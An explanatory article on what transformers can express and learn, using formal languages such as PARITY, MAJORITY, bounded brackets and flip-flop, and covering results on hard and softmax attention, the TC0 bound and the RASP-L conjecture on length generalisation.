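# Formal languages as a test of what transformers can learn, and what gradient descent contributes

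## Formal languages, transformers and gradient descent

A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule. Examples include the set of bit strings with an even number of ones and the set of correctly nested strings of brackets. Since the 1950s, computer scientists have used formal languages to measure what a given kind of machine can compute. Researchers now use them to study the transformer, the neural network architecture behind nearly all large language models. In a typical experiment, they train a small transformer to distinguish strings in a language from strings outside it, then test it on new strings. Theorists study whether any transformer could do the task.

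Formal languages suit this work because a rule determines the right answer for every string, and a short program can generate any number of labelled examples at any length. Tests in English lack this control, and a model's training text may already contain the test items. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used formal languages partly to avoid that contamination. Theory also ranks formal languages by difficulty, although the examples below show that the oldest ranking is a poor guide to which ones are hard for transformers.

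### Languages and the machines that recognise them

An alphabet is a finite, non-empty set of symbols, such as {0, 1}. A string is a finite sequence of those symbols, such as 10110, and a language is any set of strings, finite or infinite. A device recognises a language if it accepts every string in the language and rejects all others.

The simplest such device is the finite automaton. It has a finite number of states, one of which is the start and some of which are accepting, and a table that gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol. For example, the automaton for PARITY, the language of bit strings with an even number of ones, has two states, Even and Odd. It starts in Even, which is also the only accepting state. A 1 moves it to the other state and a 0 leaves it where it is. On 10110 it goes from Even to Odd, stays in Odd, moves to Even, moves to Odd, and stays in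 Odd. It therefore rejects the string, which has three ones. The automaton needs only one bit of memory for a string of any length.

A language is regular if some finite automaton recognises it. A regular language is star-free if one can describe it without counting modulo a number. Formally, the description can use finite sets of strings, union, concatenation and complement, but no operation for unlimited repetition. For example, the set of strings of a's and b's in which every a comes before every b is star-free, because it contains all strings except those with a b directly before an a. PARITY is regular but not star-free, because it depends on a count modulo 2.

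A context-free language comes from a grammar whose rules replace a single symbol regardless of its surroundings. The rule "replace S by (S)S or by nothing" generates all balanced strings of round brackets, such as (())(). No finite automaton recognises this language, because a string can open any number of brackets before it closes one, and the automaton would need a separate state for each number.

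The theory of finite automata grew out of work on neural networks. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled nerve cells as units that either fire or stay quiet at discrete moments. Stephen Kleene (1951), in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, asked which "events", meaning properties of the input so far, such a net can signal by firing one chosen neuron. The published version of 1956 showed that these are exactly the regular events. Leung (2010), in *Regular Languages and Finite Automata*, reprints Kleene's proof that no finite automaton of any other design can signal events beyond these.

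Kleene built his nets by hand. Training networks on formal languages began later, with recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and carry a state forward much as an automaton does. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) lists experiments going back to 1989 in which a network predicts which symbols may come next at each point in a string. Researchers still usually compare transformers with the LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory cell.

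### Six example languages

A handful of languages recur throughout this literature.

| Language | Rule | A member | A non-member | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | even number of ones | 1001 | 10110 | regular, not star-free |
| MAJORITY | more ones than zeros | 10110 | 1001 | context-free, not regular |
| FIRST | starts with 1 | 100 | 011 | star-free |
| Even pairs | first and last symbols agree | 010110 | 0101 | star-free |
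| Bounded-depth brackets (here depth 3) | balanced, at most three levels deep | [()[]]() | (((()))) | star-free |
| Flip-flop | every read returns the last bit written | w1 i0 r1 | w1 i0 r0 | star-free |

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, define PARITY by an even number of ones, while Butoi and colleagues require an odd number. The choice only swaps accepting and rejecting, so the language is equally hard either way. Even pairs is named after an equivalent rule, that the number of places where neighbouring symbols differ is even. A machine only needs to compare the first and last symbols to check this, although the rule resembles PARITY.

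Bracket languages, or Dyck languages, become regular when nesting depth is limited. With two kinds of bracket and at most three levels, there are only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible lists of open brackets, so fifteen states are enough to track them. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) introduced the flip-flop language, whose strings alternate instructions and bits. The instruction w writes the next bit to memory, i marks the next bit to be ignored, and r must be followed by the bit most recently written.

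The size of the automaton needed to recognize a language does not explain how hard the language is for a transformer to learn. Butoi and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. On PARITY, which needs only two states, the best run reached 60%, where guessing gives about 50%. The best run reached 100% on FIRST and on even pairs, which needs five states, and just under 100% on MAJORITY, which no finite automaton can recognize.

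### What a transformer computes

A transformer processes all positions of a string together, in a fixed number of layers. It first turns each symbol into a vector, the token embedding, and adds a second vector that depends only on the position. Without some information about order, it could not distinguish 10 from 01.

Each layer then lets positions exchange information through attention. Learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The score between position i and position j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of their dimension:

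s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. Position i receives the weighted average of all the values. A causal mask sets the scores for positions after i to minus infinity, so their weights are zero and information flows only from left to right. A transformer usually has several of these attention computations, called "heads", in each layer. It adds their output to the vector already at each position, then passes each result separately through a small feed-forward network. After the last layer, the transformer computes a probability of acceptance from the vector at the final position and accepts if the probability is at least one half.

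Attention is especially well suited to MAJORITY. If all scores are equal and the value is 1 at each one and 0 at each zero, the last position of 10110 receives the average, 3/5. The feed-forward network then only has to check whether this average exceeds 1/2, and the same weights work for inputs of any length.

FIRST instead needs all the attention to go to a single position. Suppose the first position scores 5 points above every other. It gets 94% of the weight in a string of 10 symbols but 13% in a string of 1,000. Liu and colleagues list this dilution as a possible cause of transformers' errors on the flip-flop language. Many proofs avoid the dilution by assuming hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position, but real transformers use softmax attention.

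Three further details affect what a transformer can do.

- **Layer normalisation** rescales the vector at each position. It subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant. If the entries differ very little, this magnifies the differences, and with ε at zero the magnification has no upper limit. That matters for PARITY, because flipping one bit in a string of n symbols shifts an average over the string by only 1/n.
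- **Numerical precision** is the number of bits that store each quantity. With a fixed number of bits, an attention weight of 1/n rounds to zero once the string is long enough. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that theorists therefore often let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of n.
- **Depth** is the number of layers, and it stays the same however long the input is. An automaton takes n steps in sequence to read n symbols. A transformer with four layers has four rounds of attention, so it has to replace the step-by-step procedure with a parallel one.

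### How training sets the weights

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The usual loss for recognition is cross-entropy. If the network gives a string probability p of belonging to the language, the loss is −log p when the string belongs and −log(1 − p) when it does not. Assigning probability 0.9 to the correct answer gives a loss of 0.11, while assigning 0.9 to the wrong answer gives 2.30. A network that outputs 0.5 for everything has a loss of 0.69 per string. Accuracy would not work as the loss because it changes in jumps, so it doesn't show which small adjustment would help.

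Gradient descent computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each weight, and moves every weight a small step downhill:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate. Computing the full gradient requires a pass over all the training data for every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates it from a small random batch, so each step takes less computation but is noisy.

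Adam, the most common optimiser for transformers, is a variant of SGD. For each weight, it keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and it sets the step by dividing the first average by the square root of the second. A weight with small but steady gradients can therefore move about as fast as one with large gradients.

All these methods use only local information about the slope, so they can settle on weights that do badly even when much better ones exist elsewhere.

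### Four questions to keep apart

When a transformer fails on a language, the failure can have several causes, and each calls for different evidence.

Expressivity concerns whether some setting of a transformer's weights can recognise a given language, which researchers establish by proof. The question is only meaningful if the strings can be of any length. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) points out that a maximum length makes every language finite, so a large enough network could store the answers in a table. The paper also calls expressivity a prerequisite for trainability. That holds for a rule meant to cover all lengths, but a network may still learn to handle strings of up to 40 symbols in a language that no transformer can recognise in full.

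**Does training find those weights?** Learnability is always relative to a stated training procedure and a stated supply of data. PARITY is the standard example of the gap between what a transformer can express and what training finds. According to Hahn and Rofin, David Chiang and Peter Cholak showed in 2022 how a transformer with layer normalisation can express PARITY, but found that training did not reach such a solution. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained a four-layer transformer on 65,536 examples of PARITY at length 8. Training accuracy stayed between 49.7% and 59.1% across five runs. Only 256 bit strings of that length exist, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the low accuracy.

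Changing the training procedure can change whether a transformer learns a task. The same architecture failed to learn whether a given edge exists in a graph when it received feedback only on the final answer, but learned the task when Altabaa and colleagues gave it feedback on every edge.

**Does the learned rule hold on longer strings?** Length generalisation means answering correctly on strings longer than any in the training data. No finite training set can guarantee it. For example, the rule "accept if the number of ones is even, and reject everything longer than 40 symbols" agrees with PARITY on every string of up to 40 symbols. How a model handles longer strings depends on which of the many compatible rules its architecture and training procedure favour.

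Success at the training lengths is weak evidence that a transformer has learned a rule that works on longer strings. In experiments by Altabaa and colleagues, transformers learned brackets of depth at most four at every size up to 256 when they trained at that size. When they trained only on sizes up to 32, they generalized only to a limited degree to longer strings. On MAJORITY, some transformers trained on sizes up to 32 were still reliable at 256.

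Researchers can study length generalisation in theory without modelling gradient descent. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) study an idealised learner. From all transformers that match the target on strings up to half the maximum length, it picks one that is close to the simplest by a fixed measure. They prove for which languages this choice eventually becomes correct at the full length. The proof does not establish whether SGD or Adam makes the same choice.

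A language can look hard because the training set contained too little of it. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an automaton that has two branches. One produces strings of a's, which are easy for transformers in theory, and the other produces strings with an odd number of b's, a form of PARITY. A single parameter sets how often each branch occurs. If strings of a's are rare, a transformer may do badly on them, which could be mistaken for evidence that they are the harder task. The parameter also changes the typical length of the strings, so comparing data sets with more and fewer PARITY strings does not separate the effect of frequency from the effect of length.

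The solution was to sample data sets with an exact number of occurrences without changing the choice of automaton. With this control, the transformer's error on PARITY levelled off as examples were added, while an LSTM's error fell to about a tenth of that level. A shortage of this kind of data evidently did not explain the transformer's higher error.

The mix of training strings matters as well as their number. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on flip-flop strings of 512 symbols in which 80% of the instructions were "ignore". The models appeared perfect on new strings from the same source. On strings of the same length with 98% or 10% "ignore" instructions, the models made scattered errors, although a two-layer transformer can represent the language exactly. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth of the data made no errors in any of 100 runs.

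## Checking whether a transformer can express the language

Before training a transformer on a language, a researcher can check whether any setting of the weights would recognise it at every length. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that a certain kind of transformer cannot recognise PARITY, but Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a transformer that recognises it perfectly. Both results are correct because they concern different idealisations of the transformer. Theorists have to choose how attention distributes its weight, how it breaks ties between equal scores, how many bits store a number, what information about order the network receives, and whether the number of layers may grow with the input. Any of these choices can change which languages a transformer can recognise.

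### Why hard attention cannot compute PARITY

In hard attention, each head reads from a single position. Hahn's proof uses this property together with restrictions, which set certain positions of the input string to chosen bits and leave the others free. For any hard-attention transformer and any fraction C below 1, some restriction leaves at least Cn of the n positions free but makes the output depend on at most c of them, where c does not grow with n.

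Such a restriction comes from how an attention head at one position in the first layer scores the other positions. Its score for position j depends only on the symbol at its own position, the symbol at j, and where the two positions are in the string. So for each symbol its own position might hold, we can rank all positions by the highest score they could reach. If we fix a position near the top of the ranking to the bit that gives it its highest score, no position further down can outscore it, so the head doesn't attend to any of them, whatever bits they hold.

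There are several heads at each of n positions, and fixing separate bits for each head would use up the whole string. Hahn first fixes the positions that many heads favour, since one fixed position can serve all the heads that favour it. Each remaining head then shares favoured positions with only a bounded number of others, and Hahn fixes a small random share of the bits. The Lovász local lemma, a standard tool for showing that it is possible for none of many unlikely events to happen, guarantees that some random choice works for every head at once.

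After this, each vector in the first layer depends on a bounded number of free bits. We can treat these vectors as a new, slightly more complicated input and delete the first attention layer. Repeating the argument removes the remaining attention layers one at a time.

This argument rules out PARITY. Suppose C is 0.9 and c is 50 for some transformer. In a long enough string, say 10,000 bits, 9,000 bits are free and at least 8,950 of them have no effect on the output. Flipping any one of those bits changes the correct answer, so the transformer gets one of the two strings wrong. The argument also rules out balanced brackets of unlimited depth, and it rules out MAJORITY because fixing a tenth of the bits never settles which symbol is more common. It holds whatever the size of the weights or the form of the feed-forward network.

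The argument does not apply to some languages because a few symbols can determine the answer. Hahn's example is the set of strings that contain only ones. A head can attend to a zero if there is one, and the transformer then rejects the string. Fixing a single bit to zero makes the rest of the string irrelevant, which is correct because any string with a zero is outside the language.

### Masked hard attention and the star-free languages

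Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, identified exactly which languages a transformer with one version of hard attention can recognize. Their transformer has no position embeddings, so all its information about order comes from the mask. The mask is strict, meaning that a position can attend to earlier positions but not to itself.

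The proof uses B-RASP, a small programming language in which every variable holds one true-or-false value per position. An attention instruction finds the rightmost or leftmost visible position that meets some condition and copies a value from it. If no position qualifies, it uses a default value.

A short B-RASP program recognises round brackets nested at most two deep. Each position first copies the symbols of its two neighbours, and the program uses these to mark every adjacent pair "()". It then checks that the next unmarked symbol after each unmarked opening bracket is a closing bracket, and that the last unmarked symbol before each unmarked closing bracket is an opening one. In (()()) the program marks symbols 2 to 5, and the two remaining brackets match. In ((())) it marks only the middle pair, so the next unmarked symbol after the first bracket is another opening bracket, and the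 program rejects the string. This program attends in both directions, but Yang and colleagues proved that rightmost attention to earlier positions is enough for every star-free language.

They also had to show that these transformers can recognize no other languages. Hard attention copies from a single position, so with a finite alphabet and no position embeddings, only finitely many different vectors can occur in each layer, however long the string is. A fixed number of true-or-false variables can represent these vectors, so B-RASP can imitate the transformer. B-RASP has the same power as linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe conditions such as "every symbol since the last # has been a b". Logicians already knew that this logic defines exactly the star-free languages.

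Small changes to the model alter the class of languages it can recognise. Standard transformers let a position attend to itself. Allowing this in Yang and colleagues' model reduces its expressive power, because it can no longer distinguish one symbol from two consecutive copies of it. The model then recognises only the star-free languages in which doubling a symbol never changes whether a string belongs to the language. These include FIRST but not the bracket languages.

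Position embeddings let a transformer recognise more languages. If they consist of sine and cosine waves with rational frequencies, the transformer can also test, for example, whether a position is odd or even. It then recognises exactly the regular languages in AC0, the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates polynomial in n. One such language is the set of even-length strings of a's, which is not star-free. The transformer still cannot recognise PARITY, because PARITY is not in AC0.

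Extra layers help too, and no fixed number is enough for all star-free languages. A transformer with rightmost attention can check whether a string of a's, b's and c's contains k + 1 a's with no b between them if it has k + 1 layers, but not if it has only k.

### Tie-breaking, fixed precision and the R-trivial languages

The choice between rightmost and leftmost tie-breaking affects which languages a transformer can recognise. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) proved in *Unique Hard Attention* that a transformer with a strict causal mask, no position embeddings and only leftmost tie-breaking recognises just the R-trivial languages, a small part of the star-free ones.

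Rightmost attention can imitate leftmost attention in two steps. The first step marks every position that has a qualifying position before it. The leftmost qualifying position is then the only qualifying position without a mark, so a second attention step can find it. Leftmost attention cannot imitate rightmost attention. For example, rightmost attention can retrieve the symbol just before each position by letting every earlier position qualify. Leftmost attention could do this only if the previous position were always the only earlier one that qualifies, which cannot hold at every point in the string.

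A language is R-trivial if its smallest automaton never returns to a state after leaving it, though it may stay in a state for any number of symbols. The automaton for FIRST reads one symbol, moves to an accepting or a rejecting state, and stays there. The automaton for PARITY moves from Even to Odd and back, so PARITY is not R-trivial.

The name comes from algebra. Two strings are equivalent if replacing one with the other inside a longer string never changes whether the longer string belongs to the language. The equivalence classes, combined by concatenation, form the language's syntactic monoid. The monoid is R-trivial if two strings are equivalent whenever each can be extended on the right to get a string equivalent to the other. PARITY fails this test. Adding a 1 to the empty string gives 1, and adding another gives 11, which is equivalent to the empty string, but 1 and the empty string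 are not equivalent.

Leftmost attention fits this forward-only pattern. Once a string contains a position that meets some condition, every later position that attends to the leftmost such position attends to the same one, though new symbols can still add information.

Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, found the same class for transformers with softmax attention, a fixed number of bits per number, a strict causal mask and no position encodings. With fixed precision, softmax can give non-zero weight to only a bounded number of positions, because smaller weights round to zero. Such a transformer can detect that something happened earlier in the string but cannot identify its most recent occurrence.

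Even the first of these abilities takes some care. Suppose a head must detect whether an a has occurred, but its precision lets it spread its weight over only one position. The head works after the first a. After the second, each a should get a weight of one half, but both weights round to zero and the signal disappears. Li and Cotterell's solution adds a second layer that detects an a at which the first signal was still on. Only the second a qualifies, however many follow, so this second signal stays on. The transformer's output indicates that an a has occurred if either signal is on.

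FIRST is the only R-trivial language among the six examples introduced earlier. The flip-flop language is not R-trivial because a new write can return the automaton's memory to an earlier value. Jerad and colleagues suggest that transformers therefore cannot locate the most recent write, and that this is why they struggle with flip-flops. This explanation is incomplete, since Liu, Ash and colleagues showed that a two-layer transformer can represent the language exactly. Their construction must use position information or precision that the R-trivial results exclude.

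Li and Cotterell tested their theory by training transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and testing them on strings of 41 to 500. At least one of the 15 runs reached 100% on each of the five R-trivial languages, but none did on the other seven languages. The best runs reached 52.1% on PARITY, 87.7% on brackets of depth one, and 64.8% on LAST, which depends on the last symbol. An LSTM reached 100% on all twelve languages.

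Rounding cannot explain this impressive match, because the networks used 32-bit numbers and, according to the paper, attention could still cover every earlier position at these lengths. For LAST, it also matters that the network gave its answer at an end marker placed after the string. Without position information, the network cannot identify from this marker which symbol came just before it. A network that answers at the last symbol's own position has direct access to that symbol and can compare it with the first. This may be part of the reason Butoi and colleagues' transformers could reach 100% on even pairs, which is not R-trivial either.

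### How little one symbol moves a softmax transformer

With softmax attention and unlimited precision, every position keeps some weight, so fixing a few symbols cannot stop a head from attending to the rest. Hahn proved a weaker limit for this case, showing that replacing any one symbol except the last changes the final vector by at most a constant divided by the input length n.

The proof follows the change through the layers. Suppose that all attention scores lie between −A and A. The largest weight that any single position can receive is then

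e^A / (e^A + (n − 1)e^(−A)) ≤ e^(2A) / (n − 1)

If A is 2, this weight is at most 5.5% in a string of 1,000 symbols and 0.055% in a string of 100,000. Changing the symbol at position i can change the vector at i by a large amount, but it affects the other positions only through this small weight. In the next layer, those positions pass on their changes too, but each change is of order 1/n, and so is their average. Every layer multiplies the constant in front of 1/n, so the number of layers must stay fixed.

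The bound needs several assumptions:

- The weights are the same for all lengths, and the position embeddings stay bounded, so that the scores stay bounded too.
- The functions applied at each position are Lipschitz continuous, which means that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input.
- The replaced symbol is not at the position that gives the answer, because a symbol affects its own position directly.

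For PARITY, the bound means that two long strings with opposite answers produce almost the same output. As the strings get longer, the transformer's probabilities approach one half and its cross-entropy approaches that of random guessing. It could still be perfectly accurate, since a probability of 0.500001 counts as acceptance. Hahn points out that proving softmax transformers cannot reach perfect accuracy on a related problem, evaluating logical formulas, would settle a major open question in complexity theory.

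### A transformer that recognises PARITY

Chiang and Cholak's transformer classifies every string correctly within these limits. It has two layers, two heads per layer and no causal mask. They define PARITY as the set of strings with an odd number of ones, so flipping the sign of the final score gives the version used here. They also place a marker at position 0, where the network produces its output, and count it in the length n. Let k be the number of ones. The network works as follows.

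1. The input vector at position i records the symbol, the fraction i/n, and whether i is even or odd.
2. One head in the first layer spreads its weight equally over all positions. Averaging gives every position the values k/n and 1/n.
3. The feed-forward network combines these values with i/n to compute [max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)] / n. This equals 1/n when i = k and zero everywhere else, so it flags the position whose number is the count of ones.
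4. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and the other gives more to even positions. The network subtracts the second result from the first. The difference is positive if the flag is at an odd position and negative if it is at an even one.

In effect, the network turns counting into a lookup. The string 10110 has three ones, so the network flags position 3. That position is odd, so the final score is positive. When n is even, the score is

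s = (−1)^(k+1) × 2 tanh(c) / n²

where c is a positive constant that sets how strongly the heads prefer their positions. With c = 1 and n = 6, the score for 10110 is 0.042, which gives a probability of 0.511. With n = 1,000 and an odd number of ones, the probability is about 0.5000004. Chiang and Cholak implemented the network and found that it made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, while its cross-entropy rose towards the level of guessing, as Hahn's bound predicts.

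Layer normalisation removes this weakness. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that produces the vector (s, −s, 0, …, 0) with d entries, which has mean zero and variance 2s²/d. If the constant ε is zero, dividing by the square root of the variance turns the first entry into √(d/2) when s is positive and −√(d/2) when s is negative. The size of s, and therefore the length of the string, no longer matters, and the output layer can make the transformer arbitrarily confident. Hahn's bound no longer applies because the normalisation is not Lipschitz continuous. An arbitrarily small change in s from negative to positive makes the normalised value jump by a fixed amount.

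In practice ε is always above zero. With ε at 0.00001, the value Chiang and Cholak used in training, one normalisation can magnify a difference by a factor of at most about 316. This would raise the score at n = 1,000 from 0.0000015 to about 0.0005, but the probability still approaches one half as strings get longer.

The input fraction i/n is also unusual because it depends on the length of the whole string. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) removes this dependence but adds a third layer.

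A transformer can also escape Hahn's bound if its attention scores grow with the input length n. Chiang and Cholak multiply every score by log n. If the first position's score was originally one higher than every other score, that position now receives n/(2n − 1) of the weight, more than half at any length. This allows a transformer to recognise FIRST with arbitrarily low cross-entropy. Scaling the scores also helped in training. Ordinary transformers trained on FIRST with n = 10 did hardly better than guessing at n = 1,000, while transformers with scaled scores were perfect.

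Growing scores also make softmax resemble hard attention. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) retrieves the value at a chosen position t by giving each position j the score γ(2tj − j²). This score is highest at j = t, where it is γ higher than at the neighbouring positions, so a large γ puts nearly all the weight on t. A small extra term can break ties to the left or right. With suitable position information and enough precision, a softmax transformer is therefore not confined to the R-trivial languages.

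### The TC0 limit

A transformer that has a fixed number of layers and writes no intermediate steps recognises only languages in the class TC0, as long as its precision grows at most polynomially with n. TC0 circuits have a fixed depth and polynomially many gates, as in AC0, but they also have majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. TC0 contains MAJORITY by definition, and it also contains PARITY. A majority gate with some of its inputs fixed can test whether a string has at least j ones, so a circuit can run this test for every j at once and then check whether the number of ones is even.

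Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that threshold circuits of this kind can simulate any transformer whose precision grows with log n. The proof replaces each part of the network with a circuit, and their *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) gives such circuits for the embedding, attention, feed-forward block and final classifier. The main difficulty is that attention adds up n numbers, but majority gates can do this in constant depth. Since the transformer has a fixed number of layers, the whole circuit also has constant depth.

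Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, extended the result to softmax transformers whose precision grows polynomially with n. The result also holds without any limit on precision for average-hard attention, which divides the weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. "Uniform" means that a simple procedure can generate the circuit for each input length. Without this condition, the bound would not exclude even some undecidable problems, since a separate circuit for each length can encode their answers.

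It is not known whether TC0 contains every regular language. The usual candidate for one outside TC0 is the word problem for S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Each symbol stands for one rearrangement, and a string belongs to the language if carrying out its rearrangements in order returns every object to its starting place. The language is regular because an automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement, recognises it.

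David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the S5 word problem is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve when each gate has at most two inputs and the depth grows with log n. NC1 contains all of TC0, so if a TC0 circuit could solve the S5 word problem, the two classes would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. If they differ, no transformer covered by the TC0 results can recognise this language at all lengths.

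As of August 2026, nobody had proved the assumption that TC0 differs from NC1. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, describe it as a 40-year-old open problem. Kolaitis and Sengupta, writing in the same month, also list as open whether TC0 equals P, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. A proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would have shown that TC0 differs from P too, because P contains NC1.

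Transformers of constant depth can express every regular language whose syntactic monoid contains only solvable groups, which are groups built up from simple cycles. This includes some languages with many states. Counting modulo 1,000 needs 1,000 states, but it involves only a cycle, as does the two-state swapping of PARITY. The group S5 is not solvable, so this result does not cover languages whose syntactic monoid contains it.

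### Why log n layers suffice for every regular language

A transformer can express the S5 word problem if its number of layers can grow slowly with the length of the string, because an automaton's steps can be combined in any grouping as long as their order stays the same.

Each symbol acts as a map from the automaton's states to its states. In PARITY, a 0 keeps the current state and a 1 swaps Even and Odd. Two maps in a row make another map of the same kind. Swap followed by swap is keep, and swap followed by keep is swap. One can therefore combine neighbouring maps in pairs repeatedly, instead of following one state through the whole string. For the string 10110100, this takes three rounds.

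| Round | Symbols per map | Maps |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | swap, keep, swap, swap, keep, swap, keep, keep |
| 1 | 2 | swap, keep, swap, keep |
| 2 | 4 | swap, swap |
| 3 | 8 | keep |

The final map sends the starting state, Even, to itself, so the string belongs to PARITY. Reading the symbols one at a time would take eight steps. A string of a million symbols needs only 20 rounds, because each round doubles the number of symbols that a map covers.

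This works for any finite automaton. An automaton with m states has at most m^m possible maps, regardless of string length, so a vector of fixed size can store one map and a feed-forward network of fixed size can combine two. Attention brings the two maps together. In the first round, the last position of an eight-symbol string combines its own map with that of position 7. It then reads a map covering symbols 5 and 6 from position 6, and finally a map covering symbols 1 to 4 from position 4. All other positions do the same in parallel.

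In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with depth proportional to log n can recognise every regular language. They can also solve graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a path leads from one given vertex of a network to another. This is one of the hardest problems in the class NL, so NC1 circuits cannot solve it unless NC1 equals NL.

An actual transformer has a fixed number of layers, but the result still implies that it can handle inputs up to a certain length. For connectivity, Merrill and Sabharwal show that d layers are enough for graphs with up to 2^((d − 20)/2) vertices, which is 1,024 vertices for 40 layers and more than a million for 60. The TC0 limit alone therefore cannot explain failure on the S5 word problem at moderate lengths. Letting the model write out intermediate steps also gives it more sequential computation.

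### Assumptions and language classes compared

The table lists the main results. "Exactly" means that the transformers recognise all the languages in the class and no others. "Within" means that they recognise only languages in the class, but not necessarily all of them.

| Attention | Precision | Position information | Layers | Languages | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, ties to the right | any | strict causal mask | fixed | exactly the star-free languages | Yang, Chiang and Angluin |
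| Hard, ties to either side | any | masks that include the position itself | fixed | exactly the star-free languages unaffected by doubling a symbol | Yang, Chiang and Angluin |
| Hard, ties to either side | any | strict masks and rational sine waves | fixed | exactly the regular languages in AC0 | Yang, Chiang and Angluin |
| Hard, ties to the left | fixed | strict causal mask | fixed | exactly the R-trivial languages | Jerad and colleagues |
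| Softmax | fixed | strict causal mask | fixed | exactly the R-trivial languages | Li and Cotterell |
| Softmax | fixed | position embeddings allowed | fixed | within AC0 | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| Softmax | about log n bits | position embeddings allowed | fixed | within TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Softmax | polynomial in n | position embeddings allowed | fixed | within TC0 | Chiang |
| Averaging over several positions | about log n bits | causal mask | about log n | includes all regular languages | Merrill and Sabharwal |

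The relevant row for an experiment is the one closest to the network it uses. Most practical transformers have softmax attention, position information and a fixed number of layers. The exact characterisations for softmax leave out position information, and the results that include it give only upper bounds on what a transformer can express. A particular architecture may therefore be unable to express a language even if that language is in TC0. Showing that it can requires a construction such as Chiang and Cholak's.

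### What an expressivity result cannot tell

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show whether training will find them. For example, Chiang and Cholak built a transformer by hand that recognizes PARITY, but they failed to train one with the same number of layers and heads and the same position encodings. A slight change to a single weight is enough to ruin the hand-built solution.

MAJORITY and PARITY show how much learnability can differ between languages with similar expressivity results. Hard-attention transformers can compute neither, and both are in TC0, yet Butoi and colleagues' transformers learned MAJORITY almost perfectly and PARITY hardly at all. Yang, Chiang and Angluin argue that hard attention is in some ways more realistic than softmax, because hard-attention transformers cannot compute PARITY and real transformers do not learn it. By the same reasoning, real transformers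 should also fail to learn MAJORITY, but they do learn it.

The R-trivial class fits Li and Cotterell's own experiments much better, but transformers did not reliably learn every language in it either. On one R-trivial language, accuracy averaged only 88.8% over all runs, although the best run was perfect. Yang, Veseli and colleagues note that in other experiments transformers have learned languages both inside and outside each of the established classes. They find that C-RASP, a small programming language of counts and comparisons, better predicts performance on longer strings.

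Impossibility proofs concern strings of unbounded length, so they do not by themselves explain a failure on short strings. For any chosen maximum length, some transformer can express the language on strings up to that length. Hahn's results show only that its layers, heads or weights must grow with that maximum.

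## Predicting whether a learned rule holds on longer strings

The expressivity classes above poorly predict whether a transformer that has learned a language on short strings will also handle longer ones. Researchers have predicted this better by asking whether a short program, built only from operations that suit a transformer, solves the task at every length.

### The RASP-L conjecture

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues turned this idea into a conjecture. They started from RASP, a programming language for describing what transformers compute. Each line of a RASP program acts on all positions of the string at once, as a transformer layer does. RASP has no loops or branches, because a transformer's number of layers does not grow with its input.

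RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, allows only small integers and limits what a program can do with positions. A program can compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one, but it cannot, for example, halve a position's number. Position embeddings that support such arithmetic for 20 positions are unlikely to support it for 50.

The conjecture concerns transformers that have reached nearly perfect accuracy at the training lengths. They are likely to succeed on longer strings if three conditions hold:

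- One transformer can solve the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program solves the task.
- No shorter program fits the training data but goes wrong on longer strings.

The third condition depends on the data. For example, Zhou and colleagues trained transformers to count from one given number to another. The transformers handled sequences of twice the training length when the training sequences varied in length, but did not generalise at all when every training sequence had the same length.

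Counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol, and copying a string without repeated symbols all have short RASP-L programs, and transformers generalised well on them. They generalised poorly on PARITY, addition, and copying with repeated symbols, for which Zhou and colleagues found no simple program. For PARITY and addition, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs five or more symbols longer than those in training.

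The two copying tasks show what the conjecture adds to a general preference for simple rules. If every symbol is different, a transformer can find the previous occurrence of the current symbol and output the symbol that followed it. If symbols repeat, there are several previous occurrences, and choosing the right one requires exact arithmetic on positions.

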